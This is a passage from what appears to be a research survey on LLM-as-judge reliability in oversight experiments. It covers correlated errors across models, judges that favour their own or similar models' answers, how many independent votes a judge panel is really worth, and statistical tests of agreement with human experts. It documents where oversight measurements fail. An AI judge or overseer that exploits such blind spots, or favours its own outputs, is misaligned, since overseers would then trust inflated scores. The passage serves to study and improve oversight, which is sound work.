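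*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can write and analyse programs with a given running time, simulated errors by flipping labels both at random and more systematically. The rates included 15%, the error rate of its own labels compared with human ones. The scores of all 12 models moved by nearly the same proportion, so the ranking was fairly stable. This is what the ranking condition predicts when a key's errors affect every model alike. Simulated flips can't show whether the errors of a real model reference would affect models so evenly.

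Dietz and colleagues tested the reply on real systems, the 60 best entries in a 2024 TREC search task. They compared the systems' ranking under human labels with their ranking under Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge relevance. The two rankings ordered about 8% of system pairs differently. Few of these systems used a language model evaluator themselves.

The researchers then re-sorted each system's results using Umbrela's own grades, which improved the results as judged by human labels. However, the rankings of systems by Umbrela's grades and by human labels now disagreed on 18% of pairs. Among the top 20 systems, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's grades, which alone would have suggested that search was nearly solved, but they scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human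 labels.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compared search methods that use language models with rankings built directly from human relevance labels, some of which they deliberately damaged. They found a complete reversal. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on TREC data from 2019.

| Ranking method | Score by human labels | Score by Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
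| Keyword matching | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs of passages | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Human labels, with top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Human labels, undamaged | 0.892 | 0.864 |

By human labels, even the damaged ranking beats both language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro put both language models above the undamaged ranking.

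Its judgments were much better when it compared systems of one kind. Among the rankings built from human labels, Kendall's tau between the model's order and the human order was 0.60 for the 2019 data and 0.87 for 2020. When Balog and colleagues included all the systems, it fell to 0.08 and 0.14. Systems of one kind probably share the judge's errors to a similar degree, so the bias largely cancels out between them, but not between a system that shares many of those errors and one that shares few.

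The human side of this comparison is also circular. Balog and colleagues built their best ranking from the same labels they used to score it, so it repeats every mistake in those labels. Some of the reversal could therefore come from human errors that the model judge was right to reject. Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, which is reasonable when the task is to satisfy people, but their experiment can't separate errors in the labels from errors by the judge.

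Writing style probably did not cause the reversal, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the documents as more relevant when Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote them. The judge and the search models seem to apply similar criteria for what answers a query, and hiding which model wrote a text would not remove that similarity.

In oversight experiments, the safest comparison is between overseers that use the same assistant in much the same way. Researchers also need to compare an overseer that has the assistant with one that doesn't, to find out whether the help works, but this is the riskiest comparison because the assisted overseer is likely to pick up more of the reference's errors.

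### Truth by definition

The main defence of model references is that an experiment may define a model's verdicts as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. The reference's error rate $r$ is then zero by definition, however accurate the model is. The bias therefore disappears from the formula, the reference's score of 100% is a real ceiling, and an overseer that learns all of the gold model's quirks has learned the truth as the experiment defines it.

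The logic is sound, and it makes some questions much easier to study. Researchers can create as many correct labels as they like, vary one factor at a time and know exactly when a small reward model goes wrong. Evidence that people dislike an answer the gold model prefers would not be a valid objection, because the gold model defines which answers are correct in these experiments.

When a gold model's preferences define what is good, the results describe an artificial world. To apply them to human experts, researchers must also argue that a small model falls short of the gold model in much the same way as a human overseer falls short of an expert. That argument is more plausible for some findings than for others. The finding that a limited sample of labels leaves gaps for another model to exploit should hold for many standards of correctness. A claim that a method closes 70% of the gap to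 expert judgment is harder to apply to human experts, because it depends on which mistakes the overseer and the expert would share, and the experiment excludes those mistakes by treating the gold model's answers as correct.

Alkhattab and Bokhary make the same distinction for X-rays. A dentist's reading is an adequate reference if a paper claims only that the software finds what dentists can see on the image, but not if it claims that the software detects the disease. Likewise, a score of 90% against a gold model means 90% accuracy if the claim is only about agreement with that model. If the model stands in for experts and is wrong on 10% of the items, an overseer with that score could have a true accuracy anywhere between 80% and 100%.

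Some experiments include both kinds of score. In Dai and colleagues' main tests, the gold model defined the truth, but the GPT-4o verdicts that they called human evaluation are only an estimate of what people would say.

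## How often do language models make the same mistakes?

When a test has its own answer key, researchers can count how many mistakes two models share. These counts matter for oversight experiments because scoring an overseer against a stronger model's answers overstates the overseer's accuracy if it repeats more than half of that model's mistakes. In most published measurements, models share far more mistakes than they would by chance, even when they come from different companies.

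### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's public Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

When two models both missed a question on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

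Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also match more than a third of the time. Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative, and Kim and colleagues did this with a regression. The table gives the change in matching wrong answers, in percentage points. The last row is the sum of three of the regression's coefficients.

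| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, models' accuracy mattered much more than their developer in how often they made the same mistakes. This complicates choosing a reference model for its accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also graded models against the answers of a single other model. Whichever model supplied the answers, measured accuracy was too high for weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and too low for stronger ones. The scores in an oversight experiment with a strong reference model and a weak overseer will therefore be too high more often than too low.

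Language models also make similar mistakes outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Also, an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation for both people and models.

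### Similarity beyond accuracy

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with a measure they call CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew it at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two equally accurate but independent models would reach. If the models put average probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the correct option, and every question has $m$ options, then

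$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}$$

CAPA's formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each choose a single option per question and give the same answer on 90% of four-option questions. If both are 90% accurate, they would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance, and CAPA is 0.46. If both are only 70% accurate, they would agree on 52% by chance, and CAPA is 0.79, because they must share many more mistakes to reach 90% agreement.

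Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favor models that resemble them. They asked 39 models more than 8,000 hard exam questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of the difference was deserved, since the more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. Goel and colleagues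 acknowledge that proving that similarity causes higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

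In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so the increase doesn't imply that better models agree less with people. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that more capable models agree more only with each other, which this measurement refuted. Most of the 2026 models in the sample were closed, while most of the 2024 ones were open, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its being open or closed.

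Similarity between models also matters in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks, and the student gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. The ceiling used in PGR may therefore be too low. Training on correct labels, which sets that ceiling, raised students' accuracy by 11.2 points, but Goel and colleagues estimate that students could have gained 14.1 points if they had also learned everything their supervisors knew. With the higher ceiling, the average scores give a PGR of 0.33 instead of 0.46.

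### Judges and their own answers

A model that favors similar models should favor itself most. This is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right that they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to early studies.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text has no commas or whether code passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed. For each of 12 judge models, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

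A ratio above 1 means the judge favors itself. On instruction following, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. On programming, 10 judges had ratios above 1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8 and GPT-5 at 20. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it looks, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and the ratio compares two small numbers.

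Such a ratio doesn't require a model to favor an answer because it is its own. A model that misreads a programming task will write the wrong code and may then approve it because it misreads the task again. If this is the main cause, hiding the author's name should make little difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this for medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

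In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints. Models had picked the constraints from a shared list, so judges had no writing style to recognize. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Because labels alone can bias judges, it is still worth hiding the models' names.

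Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher than such a panel did. The panel's scores also come from models, so they include any errors its members share.

### What a panel is worth

The cheapest panel is one model asked the same question many times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered a graduate-level science question 50 times. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement runs.

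Panels of different models, such as the three that Mahmoud and colleagues used to check a training judge, ought to do better. Kohli (2026) measured how much better in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, the models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority label from 100 human annotators.

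A formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges, $k$, and the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

All $k$ votes count in full when the correlation is 0, but the whole panel counts as one vote when it is 1. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding judges can't raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, and the first five judges already provide 1.96.

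| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority of nine judges, % correct | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Best single judge, % correct | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Nine independent judges, predicted % correct | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

On two of the three datasets, the panel did clearly worse than its best member, though a researcher without the correct answers wouldn't know which member that was. Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they might seem, since all nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those (9%). More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance predicted if the judges made errors independently.

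Part of the correlation comes from the task. People disagree about many of these sentences, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most annotators did not choose. This also affects human panels, which Kohli estimates are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But even on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

A panel can still be useful when its members make many of the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still performed better than each of its members.

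Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence among small open models. They used five models with two prompts each as ten judges, which picked the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Treating every vote as a separate observation can therefore change a paper's conclusion. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that did so found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each item once did not.

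Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.41 independent votes. Three judges with the small models' error correlation would have been worth about 2.1. No one appears to have published such a figure yet for newer frontier models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

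Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 0.56. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on 5% of items. The judges will then usually be marked wrong together on the mislabelled items, and their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33 even though their real errors have none. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label noise hardly affects the figure for the ten small judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter little. Wrong labels affect the correlation more when the judges are more accurate.

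Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often a whole panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics problems. On 5.2% of the problems, all 67 models were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. That is more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the estimate rests on 17 problems.

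### Another vendor

The most common precaution against shared errors is probably to choose a reference model from a different company than the overseer's. The table compares error correlations within and between model families.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
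| Chen, mixed easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Pairing models from different companies usually lowers the correlation between their errors, but much of it remains. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

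A lower correlation can also leave most shared errors in place. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, assess claims from five datasets. The correlations in the table come from probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

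Even independent models will sometimes accept the same false claim. In the three families with more than one model, error rates alone would be expected to make both models in a pair accept 4.9% of false claims within a family and 5.1% across families. Correlation added another 4.9 percentage points within families and 3.8 across them. Using a model from a new vendor can reduce only the part due to correlation, and some of that reduction is lost if the model is slightly less accurate.

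When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the small benefit was no longer statistically clear. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A researcher who can get a few hundred items with known answers would do better to measure this share for the intended pair than to rely on brand names.

Without such items, researchers can still choose models that write differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of models' responses to the same chat prompts by compressing them in pairs, because texts produced in similar ways should compress better together. Among 38 models, pairs with less similar responses by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen for their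 differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable panels.

Mixing strong and weak judges had a larger effect on independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and small open models. Weak judges' errors are more independent partly because they make many mistakes that strong judges don't. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel from 1.88 to 3.83 effective votes, and its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time with only 1.41 effective votes.

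### A different kind of judge

A judge designed for another purpose might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model only assigns a probability to each permitted answer, without writing text or giving reasons.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the decision models with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on about 5,000 rubric items with human ratings. For each decision model, they took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded items. The three language models each judged these 84 errors, giving 252 verdicts per decision model.

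| | Language-model verdicts repeating the error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

More expensive models from the same three vendors did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and passes the rest to one of the three language models. It was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the human ratings to set the confidence threshold. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

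Some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The raters also worked from each benchmark's own instructions, which may contain conventions missing from the criteria that the judges read.

The Decider is also less different from ordinary language models than it sounds. It is a fine-tuned version of one, Qwen3.8-27B, and some of its training labels came from a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. The result is good evidence that a new output format doesn't make a judge independent, but it provides little evidence about checks that work on another principle, such as running the code.

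### Contradictions as evidence

All these measurements require an answer key, and a researcher who had one would have less use for a model as the reference. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to find some shared errors without a key. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the first claim is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the second is that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and a researcher can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

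In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The researcher can see these contradictions and knows that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct verdicts.

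Depending on the dataset, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors for the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted for a tendency to say yes, and 5% to 77% for probes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false.

Checking a model's answers for contradictions is least useful for the best overseers. A model that has learned to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the check misses nearly all its remaining errors. Collecting more answers doesn't help either, because two models that agree on which claim in a pair is true give the same verdicts whether they are both right or both wrong.

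## How well do model references agree with human experts?

A contradiction check can prove some of a model's verdicts wrong, but it can't show that the rest are right. Researchers need labels that no model produced to show that. On tasks without an answer key, these usually come from experts who label a sample of the items. In published comparisons, some models agree with experts about as well as another expert would, while others barely beat guessing. The result depends on the task, which items the researchers chose, and whether the experts had seen the model's answer.

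### What a sound check needs

Experts should label each item without seeing the model's answer. An expert who reads a plausible answer first may accept it without working through the item. The comparison then measures whether experts find the answer acceptable, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the label they would have given on their own.

At least two experts should label each item, because a researcher who doesn't know how often experts agree with each other can't tell whether a model's agreement with one of them is high or low. If two experts each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, independently of each other, they will agree on 82% of the items. A model that agrees with one of them 82% of the time is doing as well as the other expert, and even a perfect model would agree with either expert only 90% of the time.

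The researchers should also correct agreement for chance and report the hard items separately, since many easy items can hide poor results on the few that experts have to think about.

In *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) sorted peer reviewers' comments on machine-learning papers by whether the reviewer was checking the paper's claims and methods ("assessment") or judging how much the work matters ("calibration"), with a third label for comments that fitted neither. Five people with training in machine learning labelled the same 470 comments without seeing any model's labels or each other's. Two panels of models also labelled the same comments, one made up of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the other of three open-weight models.

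| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two of the five people, on average | 0.555 |
| Open-weight panel and the human majority | 0.633 |
| Frontier panel and the human majority | 0.686 |
| Frontier panel and open-weight panel | 0.836 |

The open-weight panel scored 0.633 against people, but would have scored 0.836 if the frontier panel had been the reference. The two panels shared at least one tendency that people did not, each labelling 75 comments as calibration when the human majority chose that label for only 51.

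The table's comparison of models with people favors the models, because a majority of five is steadier than any one of its members and therefore easier to agree with. Compared with one person at a time, the panels had an average kappa of 0.581, close to the 0.555 between two people.

Raw agreement would have been misleading here because a judge that never used the calibration label could have matched the human majority on up to 89% of comments, compared with 91.5% for the frontier panel.

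Agreement was also lower than average on the hard items. All five people agreed on 352 comments, and the frontier panel gave the same label on 97.2% of those. On the other 118, it matched the majority only 74.6% of the time. Some of these comments may have no right answer, so the mismatches may not all be mistakes. Disagreement among the models helped show which labels were less reliable. When the three open-weight models were unanimous, their label matched the human majority 95.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% when they were not. A team with only a few hours of expert time could spend them on the items its models disagree about.

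### The alternative annotator test

A kappa of 0.686 doesn't settle whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For items with fixed categories, it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and use the labels of the others as the standard.
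2. For each item, work out what share of the others chose the model's label, and what share chose the label of the annotator set aside.
3. Let $\rho_f$ be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and $\rho_h$ the proportion on which the annotator's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho_f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is.
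5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests on related data.
6. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose researchers compare a model with expert A on 100 items. The model fits the other experts better on 10 items, A fits them better on 18, and the two tie on 72. Ties count for both, so $\rho_f$ is 0.82 and $\rho_h$ is 0.90. The model trails by 0.08, which is significantly less than the experts' allowance of 0.2 (p is about 0.01). If the comparisons with the other experts come out the same way, the model passes, even though each expert won nearly twice as many items as it did. With the crowd workers' allowance of 0.1, the model would fail on the same results.

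So the test is most lenient when the humans are experts, because their time costs the most. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for another annotator. It is harder to justify when an experiment will treat the model's verdicts as the truth, and the researcher should probably choose a much smaller allowance in that case.

The test also treats the group's opinion as correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with fixed categories, the ideal judge always predicts the majority vote, so a model that rightly overrules the majority loses the item. They also warn that a team could make its model look good by comparing it with weak annotators, so they want researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

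The test covered ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results were weaker where the annotators were experts. Without worked examples in the prompt, models passed on only one of the three expert datasets, which contained ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers. No model passed on the other two, which involved comparing chatbot conversations and rating summaries, although two models passed on the summaries when given four examples. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of color, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

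### A version for scattered labels

The original test needs the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical when each item takes a specialist an hour. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one label with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the swap doesn't raise disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

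This makes the test stricter where people agree. When experts judged whether captions matched photographs, their alpha was 0.87. Disagreement was therefore 0.13, and alpha could fall by no more than a tenth of that, to about 0.857. The best model brought it down to 0.85 and failed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35.3%). The pass rate was 47.3% with each model's best prompt, but choosing the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results makes it easier to pass by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Models have made some progress on summaries, where none had passed without examples in 2025. Replacing one expert's label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. On a dataset about loneliness,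 however, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, and replacing a person with any of the models lowered alpha to 0.61 or less.

One dataset had separate correct labels for its images, which allowed a check on the test itself. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least this accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence of accuracy, at least when the task is to recognize objects in small images.

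Passing the test is weaker evidence when agreement among the human raters, measured by alpha, is low. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Many of the datasets in which people rated AI output had an alpha below 0.2.

A bias shared by the humans and the model limits every test based on human labels, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two experts are each wrong on 10% of items and agree with each other on 82%. A model that is wrong on 15% but repeats half of each expert's mistakes will agree with each of them on 85%. Measured by agreement, the model looks better than either expert, although it is less accurate than both.

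### Physicians and news experts

One of the largest checks comes from medicine, where HealthBench includes a separate set for testing graders. The set has 29,511 judgments of whether an answer meets a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, used it to test Gemma-4-31B, an open model. Gemma's macro-F1 against the physicians' labels was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against each other, so Gemma agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

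Even so, the benchmark's results depended heavily on the grader. OpenAI had published scores for gpt-oss-120b using GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader. Gemma scored the same model 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard questions and 6.4 points lower on the part that uses criteria physicians had agreed on. Some of the difference may come from grading a fresh set of answers. But the shifts go in opposite directions, so no single correction would remove them, and *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same grader. Mahmoud and colleagues could interpret a 1.5-point drop on HealthBench only because GPT-4.1 had graded every version of their model.

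Expert guidance can greatly improve a judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, built a judge for the quality of sources in AI-written news answers. Senior specialists explained how they assess sources, and the team turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts then independently applied the standards to about 150 test sources. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on whether a state controlled the outlet.

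The team built its judge with the coding agent Claude Code and compared it to judges that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex designed on their own from a short description of the task. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the experts.

| Agreement with experts | Guided judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
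| Ranking whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The guided judge did much better on every measure, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written standards. The team also tuned the guided judge repeatedly against other expert labels, while the unaided agents saw no expert labels and had only one round of revision. The agents also had to guess what counted as a bad source. The experts' definition included commercial content and outlets writing outside their field, and a sensible judge might draw the line elsewhere. Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company has an interest in the answer, plan to test the contributions separately.

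The last row matters most for using a model to score complete answers. The judge classifies individual sources almost as experts do, but when it ranked answers by the average quality of their sources, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' rankings.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, looked for the point where judges stop agreeing with experts. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each response correct or incorrect, and the professionals who wrote the finance questions marked the responses to those.

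Five of the language models then acted as judges. Because these models had answered the questions themselves, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows the kappa with the human annotators for GPT-4o, which had answered the most finance questions correctly, and for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge | Answer it could consult | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
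|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Human-written | 0.54 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o graded responses without a human-written answer, its agreement with people was close to chance on the questions it couldn't answer itself. Writing its own answer first didn't help, because it then graded other responses against its own mistake. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the others correctly, so an average over all the questions would mostly reflect the ones it got right.

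The small Qwen model, judging with a human-written answer, agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did when judging with its own answer. Qwen was ahead in both columns, though the last column doesn't compare the two judges on identical questions because they failed on different ones.

What mattered most was that the answer was correct. On questions GPT-4o had got right, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges different answers to consult and measured their overall kappa:

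- With a human-written answer, it was 0.69.
- With GPT-4o's answer, which people had verified, it was 0.61.
- With no answer, it was 0.46.
- With a subtly wrong answer, it was 0.21.

Verifying a model's answer is therefore a reasonable substitute for writing one, and it should be faster, since each finance question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and check. Skipping verification is risky. Graders had been using GPT-4's answers to MT-Bench questions as references, but 15 of the 40 originally reviewed were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

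These figures may overstate how well the judges did when they had human-written answers. The annotators saw the same answers when they marked the responses, so a mistake in one would have misled annotators and judges in the same way. The researchers also left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors can answer more of these questions. But an experiment on overseeing stronger systems needs questions near the limit of what its reference can answer, where this weakness is likely to return.

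### Work by people and work by models

A judge's accuracy can also depend on who produced the work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students and had experts score them step by step. They also had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems, imitating students, and experts scored those the same way. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the expert's score and how often it was off by at least two points.

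| Grader | Students: exact | Students: off by 2+ | Models: exact | Models: off by 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
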